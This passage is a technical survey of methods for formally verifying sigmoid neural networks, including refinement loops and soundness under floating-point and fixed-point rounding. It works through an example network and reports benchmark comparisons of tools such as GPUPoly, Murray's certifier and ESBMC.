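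Take the running example on [−1, 1] with VeriNet's lines, which allow y to reach 0.2044. Suppose the solver returns x = 0.9 with an output of 0.187. At this input the abstraction sets the first sigmoid to 0.8946, but sigmoid(1.8) is only 0.8581. The added upper bound is

- 0.8581 + 0.1050(a − 1.8) for a ≤ 1.8
- 0.8581 + 0.1217(a − 1.8) for a > 1.8

The right-hand segment is the tangent at 1.8. The left-hand segment has the slope of the sigmoid at −2, the smallest slope on that side. With this one addition, the abstraction limits y to at most 0.1554, which proves the property. The number of rounds depends on which counterexample the solver finds. If it had returned x = 0.75, the new bound would still allow y = 0.1611 at x = 1, and the loop would need another round.

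Each two-segment bound adds a case distinction, as a ReLU does, so any solver that handles ReLUs can handle it. Because too many of these bounds slow the solver down, the method adds at most 30 in the first round and doubles this limit each round after that. In a test on ten MNIST cases where the limit grew by half each round, the method solved all ten with a starting limit of 10 but only seven with a starting limit of 50.

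The main experiments concern changes such as shear or fog, which are hard to describe by a distance between images. Wu and colleagues trained a generator network to produce such changes and attached it to the classifier. The generator ends in one sigmoid per pixel value, so the combined network has 784 sigmoids for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the average size of the largest change, in the generator's own units, for which each method could prove that the answer stays the same:

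| Dataset and networks | Lines only | Plus splitting of ReLUs | Plus two-segment refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest pair | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| MNIST, largest pair | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10, first pair | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, last pair | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

Refining the sigmoids helped in all ten pairs tested, but in these four it added less than splitting the ReLUs had. It also took longer, with the average time for the smallest MNIST pair rising from 8 to 84 seconds, partly because the proofs covered larger changes.

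The gains were larger on ordinary robustness benchmarks for networks with sigmoid hidden layers. Adding refinement to PRIMA, which bounds groups of neurons jointly, raised the number of images proved robust from 57 to 96 on the deepest fully connected network, and by 7 to 13 on the other three. α,β-CROWN solved 29 of the 35 sigmoid cases from VNN-COMP 2021 for which an attack found no counterexample, and PRIMA with refinement solved one of the remaining six.

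They also tried adding the detail in advance, with two or three segments on each side of every sigmoid. This gave smaller certified changes than refinement on all six MNIST pairs, and three segments did better than two on only one of them. Most of the added detail is irrelevant to the property, but the solver still has to process it. NEVER had the same problem when it started with very narrow boxes.

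Each round excludes the counterexample that triggered it, but the loop may never end, because the next counterexample can lie right beside the last one. The loop works well when a few sigmoids cause most of the looseness. It stalls when hundreds of them each contribute a little, or when the solver can't finish a round within its time limit.

### Star sets in NeVer2

NeVer2, the successor to NEVER, follows sets of values through the network instead of separate lines for each neuron. It uses star sets, which have the form

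{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

Here c is a centre, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities constrain the coefficients α. Applying a layer's weights and biases changes only c and V, so this step is exact. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, NeVer2 either splits the star into two exact parts or encloses the result in one larger star. Guidotti, Demarchi and colleagues explain in *Abstraction-based methods for the Verification of Neural Networks with NeVer2* that only enclosure is possible for the sigmoid.

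*Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) tests whether counterexamples can help choose which ReLUs NeVer2 splits. The method samples an output that violates the property in the abstraction and searches for an input that comes close to producing it. It then ranks the neurons by their influence at that input. The paper compares two versions of this ranking with NeVer2's existing method, which splits the neurons with the largest approximation error. All three methods split six neurons.

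The test used nine networks from a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, all of which satisfy the property. The existing method, which is guided by a measure of looseness, proved all nine. The two versions guided by counterexamples, which involve random sampling, succeeded in 58 and 55 of 90 runs. Demarchi and Guidotti suspect that the ranking in these versions goes out of date, because it is computed once, before any splitting. The existing method measures the error again in each layer after it has split neurons in earlier ones.

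*NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024), the journal paper on the tool, covers both sigmoid and ReLU networks. But according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the version that competed supported only ReLU layers, and NeVer2's *Command-line interface* page gives the same restriction for verification. NEVER began with sigmoid networks, but its successor may not accept them, so an engineer should check the version before planning a proof around it.

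### Merging neurons

Refinement can also start from a smaller network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* merges neurons that influence the output in the same direction, choosing the merged weights so that the output can only increase. If the smaller network stays below the limit, so does the original. If it produces a spurious counterexample, the method undoes some of the merges and tries again. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes how the counterexample guides the choice of which merges to undo. The published method is for ReLU networks, but the inequality behind a merge requires only that the activation be increasing and never negative. The sigmoid meets both conditions, so the merging step could carry over. However, the solver still couldn't treat the sigmoids in the merged network exactly. With ReLU, the loop always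 ends with an answer because it can fall back on checking the original network with a complete solver. Merging would not help with the running example, because its two neurons push the output in opposite directions.

### The sigmoid as a differential equation

Verisig, a tool by Ivanov and colleagues, avoids lines altogether. It uses the fact that the slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s). For a fixed weighted sum a, let g start at 1/2 and change over time according to

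dg/dt = a g(1 − g).

After one unit of time, g equals sigmoid(a). The equation contains only products and differences, so a tool that bounds the behaviour of physical systems over time can also process the network. This suits networks that control a machine, because the machine's motion is usually described by differential equations too.

Ivanov and colleagues also proved that verification is decidable for networks with a single layer of sigmoids. This is consistent with Pulina and Tacchella's remark about undecidability, which concerned arithmetic with such functions in general. A network with one sigmoid layer produces only formulas of a special kind. The running example has one such layer, so a complete method for it exists in principle. Wu and colleagues call the decision procedure computationally prohibitive, and the practical tools for sigmoid networks are incomplete.

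## Making the refinement loop sound for the floating-point network

The refinement loops described so far prove properties of the real-arithmetic network. No published verifier appears to extend such a loop to the floating-point network, although most of the necessary techniques exist. Wu and colleagues refine their sigmoid bounds after each spurious counterexample, but they define the network over real variables. Murray bounds the rounding error over a whole region but excludes sigmoids. DeepPoly encloses sigmoids between lines and accounts for rounding, but it computes its bounds once and can't refine them if they are too loose.

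A verifier can make the refinement loop sound for the floating-point network in three ways. It can prove the real-arithmetic property with a margin larger than the deviation, add a rounding term to its bounds at every operation, or start with low-precision arithmetic and refine the precision. In the examples below, the program computes each sigmoid with correct rounding and stores it in the format under discussion.

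### Proving a stricter limit

The simplest design leaves the loop unchanged and gives it a stricter limit. Let D be a bound on the deviation over the whole region, such as the bound from the layer-by-layer recurrence. To show that the program never exceeds c, the loop proves that the real-arithmetic network never exceeds c − D. Any real-arithmetic verifier can do this, provided it rounds its own calculations outward and no operation in the program can overflow.

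For the running example, D is u. The earlier argument for float32 works in every format here because each sigmoid value is off by at most u/2, the subtraction is exact, and negative inputs can't break the limit.

The loop must therefore prove y ≤ 0.16 − u. The table shows whether the two earlier proofs, one with 14 interval pieces and one with four pieces bounded by lines, already establish this bound.

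| Format | D = u | Limit to prove in real arithmetic | Interval proof (bound 0.1593) | Linear proof (bound 0.1524) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00000006 | 0.1599999 | carries over | carries over |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 0.1595 | carries over | carries over |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.1561 | fails | carries over |
| E4M3 | 0.0625 | 0.0975 | fails | fails |

In bfloat16, the interval proof fails on only two of its pieces, [0.75, 0.8125] and [0.8125, 0.875]. Halving both lowers the worst bound to 0.1559, so 16 pieces are enough.

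In E4M3, no amount of splitting helps. The real-arithmetic network reaches 0.1497 at x = 1, so the loop would be trying to prove something false. In general, the bound that this design gives for the program is

real-arithmetic maximum + looseness of the abstraction + D.

Refinement shrinks the looseness towards zero but doesn't change the network's rounding error. For the limit of 0.16, D has to be below the margin of 0.0103. Here that requires a format with at least seven significand bits, and E4M3 has only four.

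If D is larger than the margin, further refinement cannot fix this. The engineer can either keep the two sigmoid values in float32, which makes D negligible, or raise the limit to 0.22. With the higher limit, the loop has to prove y ≤ 0.1575, which the four-piece linear proof already does.

A failed proof doesn't show that the program violates the property. As shown earlier, the E4M3 program that computes 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) and rounds after each operation satisfies the property, although its rounding bound is even larger. This design can't prove that it does, because it allows for combinations of rounding errors that never occur.

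### Classifying a counterexample

When the loop finds a counterexample in the abstraction, it has to check it against both the deployed floating-point network and the real-arithmetic network. It should run the deployed program on the input and compute the real-arithmetic output in high precision with outward rounding.

If the solver returns an input that the format can't represent, the loop should test the nearest representable inputs in the region. For x = 0.9 in E4M3, these are 0.875 and 0.9375, and both violate the property.

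| Program's output | Real-arithmetic output | What the loop should do |
|---|---|---|
| above c | any | Stop and report the violation |
| at most c | above c | Stop trying to prove the property through the real-arithmetic network |
| at most c | above c − D, at most c | Reduce D, or search nearby for a violation |
| at most c | at most c − D | Refine the sigmoid bounds |

**The program violates the property.** The property is false for the deployed network, whatever the real-arithmetic network does. To find the cause, an engineer can check the real-arithmetic output. If it also exceeds c, the trained function causes the violation, and higher precision won't help. If it doesn't, rounding caused the violation.

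When the limit is lowered to 0.14, the E4M3 program that rounds after each operation satisfies the property, but the real-arithmetic network violates it. At x = 1, the real-arithmetic network outputs 0.1497, while the program returns 0.125, its maximum output. The refinement loop therefore can't prove the property with any abstraction that contains the real-arithmetic network.

A proof would have to follow the program's actual rounding. The loop could keep splitting the input region until each piece contains a single representable number, then run the program on it. This always ends because the region contains finitely many such numbers, but it is practical only for very small input spaces. It is usually better to relax the limit or retrain the network, since the program satisfies the property only because of its particular rounding errors, which a new library version could change.

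Sometimes a counterexample to the stricter limit does not violate the original limit in either the program or real arithmetic. A loop that treats every such counterexample as spurious and refines the sigmoids in response can run forever. For example, with the original limit of 0.16 and a correctly rounded sigmoid in E4M3, the input x = 1 gives 0.125 in the program and 0.1497 in real arithmetic. Both are within the original limit, but 0.1497 is above the stricter limit of 0.0975, so even a perfect abstraction of the sigmoids would still allow this counterexample.

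In this situation the loop should try to lower D, for instance by recomputing it on a smaller part of the region or by using measurements from a float64 run. It should also run the program on nearby inputs, because a real-arithmetic output so close to the limit makes a violation more likely. Here the next E4M3 number down, 0.9375, causes a violation.

At x = 0.375, by contrast, the real-arithmetic output is 0.0865, which is below the stricter limit. If the abstraction allows a violation there, its sigmoid bounds are too loose, and refining them will eventually remove the counterexample.

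### Adding a rounding term at every operation

A single D for the whole network can be pessimistic because it doesn't use the information the verifier has about individual values. The alternative is to build the rounding errors into the abstraction. *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (Miné, 2004) presents a way to do this for avionics software, to prove that a program never overflows or divides by zero.

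Methods that track relationships between variables rely on laws of algebra that floating-point arithmetic breaks. In real arithmetic, if X − Y ≤ c and Y − Z ≤ d, then X − Z ≤ c + d. Miné's lecture slides, *Non-linear and Floating-Point Abstractions*, point out that this step is unsound for floating-point subtraction. For example, take X = 1, Y = 32 and Z = −1 in E4M3. The program computes X − Y as −32 and Y − Z as 32, so the rule would give X − Z ≤ 0, but X − Z is 2.

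Miné therefore translates each floating-point expression into a real-arithmetic one that includes the possible rounding errors. It has the form

A₀ + A₁v₁ + … + A_n v_n,

where the v's are the program's variables and the A's are intervals. Each operation adds two error terms. The relative term takes the largest absolute value in each coefficient of the operands and multiplies it by [−2u, 2u]. The absolute term is an interval around zero as wide as the smallest positive number in each direction. The factor is 2u instead of u because the method covers every IEEE rounding mode.

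For the float32 expression X − 0.25X, the result is roughly

[0.7499…, 0.7500…] X + [−2.35 × 10^−38, 2.35 × 10^−38].

For X between 0 and 1, this gives an upper bound just above 0.75, while plain interval arithmetic would give 1. By Miné's Theorem 1, the translated expression always contains the program's result, as long as the program can't overflow or divide by zero. The verifier can then use ordinary real algebra.

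The theorem also allows the verifier to compute the coefficients in any number format, as long as it rounds outward. Plain interval analysis, by contrast, becomes unsound if the verifier uses a more precise format than the program.

For nonlinear functions, Miné replaces the argument with an interval and applies the function to that interval. For a sigmoid, this would lose the relationship between the neurons and bring back the bound of 0.6119. It is better to keep the two lines around each sigmoid and move each outward by the sigmoid's rounding error e. This extends the published method only slightly, since the computed sigmoid stays within e of the exact one.

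On the piece [0.75, 1] of the running example, the lines give y ≤ 0.1524. Moving them outward by u/2 each adds u. Miné's rule for the subtraction then adds 2u times the sum of the two sigmoid values, which is up to about 3.2u. The total is

0.1524 + 4.2u,

or 0.1545 in float16, which proves the property on this piece, and 0.1689 in bfloat16, which doesn't. The bfloat16 proof fails because the rule bases the error on the two operands, although this subtraction is exact. A verifier that recognises exact subtractions can omit the term, which reduces the bound to 0.1563 and completes the proof.

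Such terms can weaken the analysis much more in a larger network. Murray compared the certifier that subtracts a single error bound at the output with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that adds a rounding term to every product in its analysis. The comparison used the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust. On CIFAR-10, accounting for float32 rounding reduced this share from 41.26% to 3.00% for GPUPoly, and from 35.95% to 27.52% for Murray's certifier. On MNIST, the share fell by less than half a percentage point for both. Murray attributes the difference to GPUPoly's terms compounding with both the depth and the width of the network, while the single bound compounds only from layer to layer.

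The developer of one of the tools made the comparison, but it favours GPUPoly in two ways. GPUPoly had to prove robustness over a smaller region, and the test configuration left out some of its rounding terms. Operation-by-operation terms aren't always loose, since local knowledge gives a tight bound for the exact subtraction above. For ReLU networks of this size, though, a single bound at the output looks like the better starting point.

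A third option, between these two, is to track the real values and the rounding errors separately. *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations* describes Fluctuat, an analyser that keeps each variable's real value, its floating-point value and the error between them. Fluctuat applies its relational bounds to the real values first, then derives the errors and the floating-point values. In a refinement loop, this separation would let the verifier determine whether loose sigmoid bounds or rounding error is the larger obstacle.

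### Absorbing rounded weights into intervals

D doesn't include the error from converting the trained weights to a narrower format. If the proof has to cover that error too, it can use interval weights.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) defines an interval neural network, in which every weight and bias is an interval. For a given input, its possible outputs are all those produced by some choice of values from the intervals. The paper uses interval neural networks to shrink ReLU networks by merging groups of neurons. Each merged neuron gets an interval that runs from the smallest weight to the largest, multiplied by the number of neurons merged. Without this factor the result would be unsound. For example, two neurons that each contribute 1 to a sum contribute 2 together, but a merged neuron with weight 1 would contribute only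 1.

Merging also depends on the activation function. In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) give an example with a leaky ReLU, which halves negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. One hidden neuron is positive and the other negative, so they push two of the outputs in opposite directions, and a single merged neuron can't do this. Sotoudeh and Thakur identify the conditions an activation function must meet and extend the method to other activation functions, including the sigmoid.

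Neither paper deals with rounding, but accounting for rounded weights is easier than merging neurons. If a trained weight w doesn't overflow or become subnormal when the program stores it, the stored weight lies between w − u|w| and w + u|w|. Replacing each weight with this interval produces a network that contains both the trained and the stored versions, for any activation function.

The same intervals can also account for rounding in the weighted sums. By the backward error analysis described earlier, a computed dot product equals the exact dot product with each weight changed by a relative amount of at most γ_n. These changes depend on the input, but an interval network allows different weights for each input. The biases also need small intervals to cover their own rounding and any subnormal results.

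The weights of the running example, 2 and 1, are exact in every format. Suppose instead that they are only the stored versions' nominal values, so that each weight may be off by one bfloat16 rounding, and that the program then rounds each product as well. The weights then lie within about 2 ± 0.016 and 1 ± 0.008. The largest output is

sigmoid(2.016) − sigmoid(0.992) ≈ 0.1529.

Adding 0.0039 for the two rounded sigmoid values gives 0.1568, so the property still holds. In E4M3, rounding the weights alone raises the maximum to 0.1747, which is above the limit.

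Linear bounds also work with interval weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), which considers an attacker who changes bits of the stored weights, bounds a sigmoid multiplied by an interval weight between two lines. Because the sigmoid is never negative, the product is largest at the upper end of the weight's interval and smallest at the lower end, so the verifier can use the upper end for the upper line and the lower end for the lower line. Refining the sigmoid tightens these lines but doesn't narrow the weight intervals, so the intervals impose the same kind of limit as D.

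### Refining the precision

The designs so far bound the rounding errors. A verifier can also model the rounding exactly, by translating every floating-point operation into logic on individual bits and passing the formula to a solver, but these formulas are large. According to the slides *Abstraction techniques for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Brillout, Kroening and Wahl, 2009), going from 5 fraction bits to 52, as in float64, makes a circuit for multiplication or division about 24 times as large and a circuit for addition about 5 times as large.

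Brillout, Kroening and Wahl (2009), in *Mixed abstractions for floating-point arithmetic*, reduce the size by making precision the thing to refine. For a program with precision p, their method chooses a smaller precision q and alternates between two simplified versions of the program:

- The relaxed version lets each operation return any p-bit number between the two q-bit neighbours of the exact result. If this version has no violation, neither does the program.
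- The restricted version keeps only those runs in which every exact result fits into q bits. If this version has a violation, so does the program.

If the relaxed version has a violation that the program doesn't have, the method raises q for the operations whose results were wrong. If the restricted version has no violation, the method checks whether the solver's proof relied on the restriction, and raises q for the operations where it did. Since q never has to exceed p, the method always ends with an answer.

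The relaxed version works well on the running example. Suppose the solver treats each sigmoid as a single operation and reduces only the precision of the two sigmoids. At q = 4 and x = 1, it allows sigmoid(2x) to be as high as 0.9375 and sigmoid(x) as low as 0.6875, so y can be 0.25. The largest possible output falls as q rises:

| q | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest y in the relaxed version | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1719 | 0.1641 | 0.1563 |

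The proof succeeds at q = 8. The same calculation covers bfloat16, float16, float32 and float64 in any rounding mode, because each of these formats rounds the exact sigmoid to a number between the same two 8-bit neighbours. The solver still has to use intervals or lines to bound the exact sigmoid over all inputs, so the calculation replaces only the rounding allowance.

The restricted version is useless for sigmoids. The exponential of a non-zero rational number is always irrational, so the exact sigmoid of a non-zero floating-point number never fits into a finite number of bits, and the restricted version allows only the run with x = 0. Neither version helps with some formulas in ordinary arithmetic. Brillout and colleagues give the example of checking whether (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). At any reduced precision, the relaxed version allows a difference and the restricted version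 rules it out, so neither result settles the question.

*An Approximation Framework for Solvers and Decision Procedures* (Zeljić, Wintersteiger and Rümmer, 2016) drops the requirement that the simplified program contain the original or be contained in it. Its method searches for a violation in a small format with normal rounding, starting at 3 significand bits and 3 exponent bits. It then recomputes the candidate at full precision. If the violation disappears, it compares the two runs operation by operation and raises the precision where the relative error grew most.

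Suppose the deployed format is float16 and the search, having reached the precision of E4M3, finds a counterexample at x = 0.875 with y = 0.1875. Recomputing in float16 gives y of about 0.146, so the counterexample is spurious. The recomputed run also shows why it is difficult to choose which operation to refine. The relative error is under 3% for the sigmoids and 28% for the subtraction, so the published ranking puts the subtraction first. But the subtraction itself is exact and only magnifies the sigmoids' relative errors, so raising its precision changes nothing.

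A real-arithmetic verifier can serve the same purpose as the small format. *Exploring Approximations for Floating-Point Arithmetic using UppSAT* (Zeljić, Backeman and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that can replace floating-point arithmetic with smaller floating-point formats, fixed-point numbers or real numbers. The sigmoid loop could likewise find candidates in real arithmetic, then confirm or reject each one by running the deployed program.

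Finding no violation in such an approximation does not by itself prove the property, because rounding in the approximation may have hidden a violation. The 2016 method then takes the part of the formula that caused the contradiction and checks it at full precision. Its results reflect this extra check. On 214 test problems, most from the verification of numerical C programs, it was about ten times as fast as the solver Z3 when a solution existed. When none existed, meaning the property was true, it solved 64 problems, compared with 59 for Z3 and 76 for a version of MathSAT that searches over floating-point intervals. D'Silva, Haller and colleagues apply that interval search to control software in *Numeric Bounds Analysis with Conflict-Driven Learning* and describe it as sound and complete for the range of a floating-point variable.

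None of these methods has been tested on sigmoid networks, and the size of the formulas is a serious obstacle. One example from Zeljić and colleagues is a simple controller with five arithmetic operations per step. The exact formula for 100 steps in float64 has 13.3 million clauses, and Z3 did not solve it within an hour. A single layer that connects 784 neurons to 784 others has more than 600,000 multiplications.

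## Choosing a verifier that accounts for rounding, and checking its verdict

Few existing verification tools account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NeVer2 and several others as tools that assume real arithmetic. The exceptions bound the rounding errors, analyse the network as a program, or require a network that uses integers instead of floating point.

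### What each tool covers

ERAN, an open-source analyser from ETH Zürich, includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly. DeepZ represents the possible values of the neurons as linear expressions with shared error terms. DeepPoly uses the linear bounds described earlier, and GPUPoly runs DeepPoly's analysis on a graphics processor. Like MIPVerify, FMIPVerify passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, but it uses intervals to account for rounding. QNNVerifier translates the network into C and passes it to a general software verifier, as do Manino and colleagues.

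| Tool | Computation covered | Sigmoid | Size and cost in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, DeepPoly | Floating-point network | Yes | Far slower than GPUPoly |
| GPUPoly | float64 as shipped, float32 after a change | Tested here only on ReLU | 2.3 million weights, about 0.1 to 0.6 s per input on a GPU |
| FMIPVerify | Floating-point network | Not exactly | Images of 7 × 7 pixels |
| Murray's certifier | Floating-point network, any summation order | No | 4.2 million weights, 2 to 16 ms per input on a laptop |
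| C code with a software verifier | The C program | In principle | Up to 170,000 parameters, few cases solved in 15 minutes |
| Fixed-point encoding | Integer program | No | 269,000 weights, about 7 minutes per query |

For a sigmoid network in float32, the options are therefore DeepPoly, which has no refinement loop, or a real-arithmetic verifier that refines sigmoids, such as VeriNet or α,β-CROWN, with a separate bound on the deviation. I would start with the second option, because the deviation is usually tiny in float32 and the sigmoid bounds are the harder part.

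*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) may not account for rounding, although its title suggests that it does. Murray places it among methods that bound the difference between a network and its quantised version while assuming that both execute in real arithmetic. If this classification is right, the guarantee does not cover rounding error in either program.

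### What soundness costs Murray's certifier

Murray measured verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust. All six networks use ReLU and run in float32. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 features per input, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. The last column shows results with a rounding bound tightened using float64 measurements.

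| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Verified, real arithmetic (%) | Verified, float32 (%) | Verified, float32 with measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

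Accounting for rounding loses less than four percentage points everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where it loses 19. Rounding matters most when the input is large compared with the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 input is on average about 207 times as long as the perturbation the certifier has to cover. The ratio is only 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. An engineer can calculate this ratio before running anything.

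Width matters less. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the share of inputs that lost their certificate to rounding rose from 0.42% to 5.93%. Measurements reduced that share to at most 1.4%.

The CIFAR-10 result was weak even before accounting for rounding. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the test images were not robust, and the real-arithmetic check certified 46.1%. Neither method settled the remaining 20.5%, which suggests that the Lipschitz constant is too loose for this network.

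In float64, accounting for rounding costs nothing on any model. In float16, the certifier proves nothing at all, even with measurements.

The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the outputs of a verified certifier on three models, which is good evidence that this part is correct. The code for the rounding bounds has only had a careful audit.

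### The format that GPUPoly certifies

GPUPoly has separate modes for float64 and float32 networks. ERAN always gives it weights and inputs in float64, which selects the float64 mode. An engineer who runs ERAN unchanged on a float32 network therefore gets a certificate for float64 execution, although the deployed program runs in float32.

Murray changed ERAN to select the float32 mode. This mode also does its own calculations in float32, and rounding them outward makes the bounds much wider. To separate the two effects, Murray built another version that calculates in float64 but allows for float32 rounding in the network's products.

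| Test set | GPUPoly, real arithmetic (%) | GPUPoly, modified for float32 (%) | GPUPoly, its own float32 mode (%) | Murray's certifier, float32 with measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 70.06 |

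The comparison favours GPUPoly. The modified version omits the rounding terms for additions and inputs, so it is not a sound float32 verifier. It also certifies a smaller region, because GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel while Murray's certifier limits the length of the whole change, and Murray chose a pixel-wise region that fits inside the certifier's. Even so, GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks.

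The comparison doesn't show that Murray's method is generally more precise. All five networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which suits a certifier based on those constants. GPUPoly verified more on CIFAR-10 when neither tool accounted for rounding. The ranking could reverse on an ordinary network with a large Lipschitz constant.

GPUPoly may also fail to cover every summation order. For each product, the tool moves the bounds outward by one unit in the last place, then adds the results with outward rounding. Its developers state that this covers every order of addition, and Murray takes this as given. The Order3 sum from the earlier tests is a counterexample. If the analysis adds the 512 ones first, its result stays within a few units of 512, but a program that adds ω first returns 0. Anyone who relies on GPUPoly therefore also needs to find out which order the deployed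 program uses.

### Verifying the network as a C program

Translation to C avoids these questions of interpretation, but the verifier has to reason about the program at the level of individual bits. Manino and colleagues tested current tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs range from a single activation function to a complete network, and the property being checked holds in 450 of them.

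Eight software verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition, SV-COMP. Each run had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. On average, a verifier gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3%, and no answer in the rest.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | False proofs | Correct violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
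| 2LS | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CBMC | 66 | 0 | 305 | 121 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 0 | 71 | 82 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |

The average hides a difference that matters for anyone who wants a proof. Most of the wrong answers are false alarms, which an engineer can detect by running the program on the reported input. Only PeSCo declared false properties proved. But even ESBMC, which found the most proofs, proved only 76 of the 450 true properties. (All five researchers work on ESBMC, although they say they made no changes to it for the test.)

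The tools did best on single layers of two to ten values, where they answered 42% of cases correctly on average. For complete networks, the average was below 10% in every category. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 cases with networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, ten of them on the smallest networks, whose layers are four neurons wide. On wider networks, it found violations but no proofs. CBMC was the only tool that answered any cases on the networks from VNN-COMP, which have 64 to 512 neurons.

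Sigmoids add another difficulty because they call the exponential function in C's mathematical library, which many software verifiers don't model. On the 57 cases that test a single activation function, CBMC gave 23 correct answers and 33 wrong ones. The benchmark tests the sigmoid on its own, but its complete networks use ReLU, tanh or SoftSign, so it has no result for a sigmoid network.

Supplying the library's source code helped some tools and hurt others. With the MUSL library, nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka disappeared, with almost no loss of correct ones. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more answers than before, but most of them were wrong. ESBMC solved fewer cases, probably because it had more code to analyse.

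Newer versions are not reliably better. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 cases correctly. The 2025 version solved 231 but also gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114. A software verifier can be useful for checking one activation function or a very small controller, but on larger networks it is more likely to run out of time than to produce a proof.

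### Changing the deployed arithmetic

An engineer who can still change the deployment can make the computation easier to verify by using fixed-point arithmetic. A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a fixed scale factor. In the format Q4.4, for example, four bits hold the sign and integer part and four hold the fraction, so neighbouring numbers are always 1/16 apart.

Integer addition is exact as long as it doesn't overflow, so the order of the terms doesn't matter. A typical program multiplies and adds using wide integers, then shifts the total right to return to the original format. The shift discards the lowest bits, which rounds the result down. Each neuron's weighted sum is therefore rounded once instead of hundreds of times.

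A proof for real arithmetic still may not hold for a quantized network. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2022), give an example where the original network's output is always at least 2.09375. In Q4.4 fixed-point arithmetic, the output can be 2.0625, because the program rounds the input 2.09375 down to 2.0625.

They describe the integer program exactly in a form that a mixed-integer solver accepts. Such solvers have no shift operation, so the encoding uses two inequalities. If v is the value after division by 2^F, the result must be an integer k with

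v − c ≤ k ≤ v, where 1 − 2^−F ≤ c < 1.

To shift 55 right by two places, for instance, the encoding divides by 4 to get 13.75. With c = 0.75, the integer k must lie between 13 and 13.75, so k is 13.

With eight threads, their tool solved all 315 MNIST cases within the time limits, including cases for two networks with two layers of 256 neurons each. An earlier method that translates the arithmetic into logic on bits solved none of them. On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, their tool was faster on the cases it finished but timed out on 20 of 180 even with eight threads, while the earlier method timed out on five.

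The encoding supports ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions, but not the sigmoid. In an 8-bit format, however, a sigmoid has only 256 possible inputs, so the program can store its values in a table and the proof can use the same table. This also removes any uncertainty about the mathematical library.

In the running example, the choice of format can change the verdict. If the table rounds each sigmoid value down, the property y ≤ 0.16 fails at two of the 33 Q4.4 inputs in [−1, 1]. The table gives 13/16 and 10/16 at x = 0.75, and 14/16 and 11/16 at x = 1, so the output is 3/16 = 0.1875 at both inputs.

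Q3.5 also uses eight bits but has one more fraction bit. Rounding the second sigmoid down raises the output by less than 1/32, and rounding the first one down can't raise it, so the output stays below 0.1497 + 0.0313 = 0.1810. The output must also be a multiple of 1/32, so it is at most 5/32 = 0.15625, and the property holds. An 8-bit program can therefore satisfy the property, even though the 8-bit E4M3 program from the first section does not.

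The proof still has to treat large values the same way the program does. Mistry and colleagues replace any result outside the format's range with the nearest limit. Their formulas give limits of −128 and 127 for eight bits, but their worked examples use −256 and 255, which would require nine bits. An engineer using the method should check these constants against the hardware. Converting a network to fixed point also produces a different network, so its accuracy has to be tested again.

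### Rounding in the verifier's own calculations

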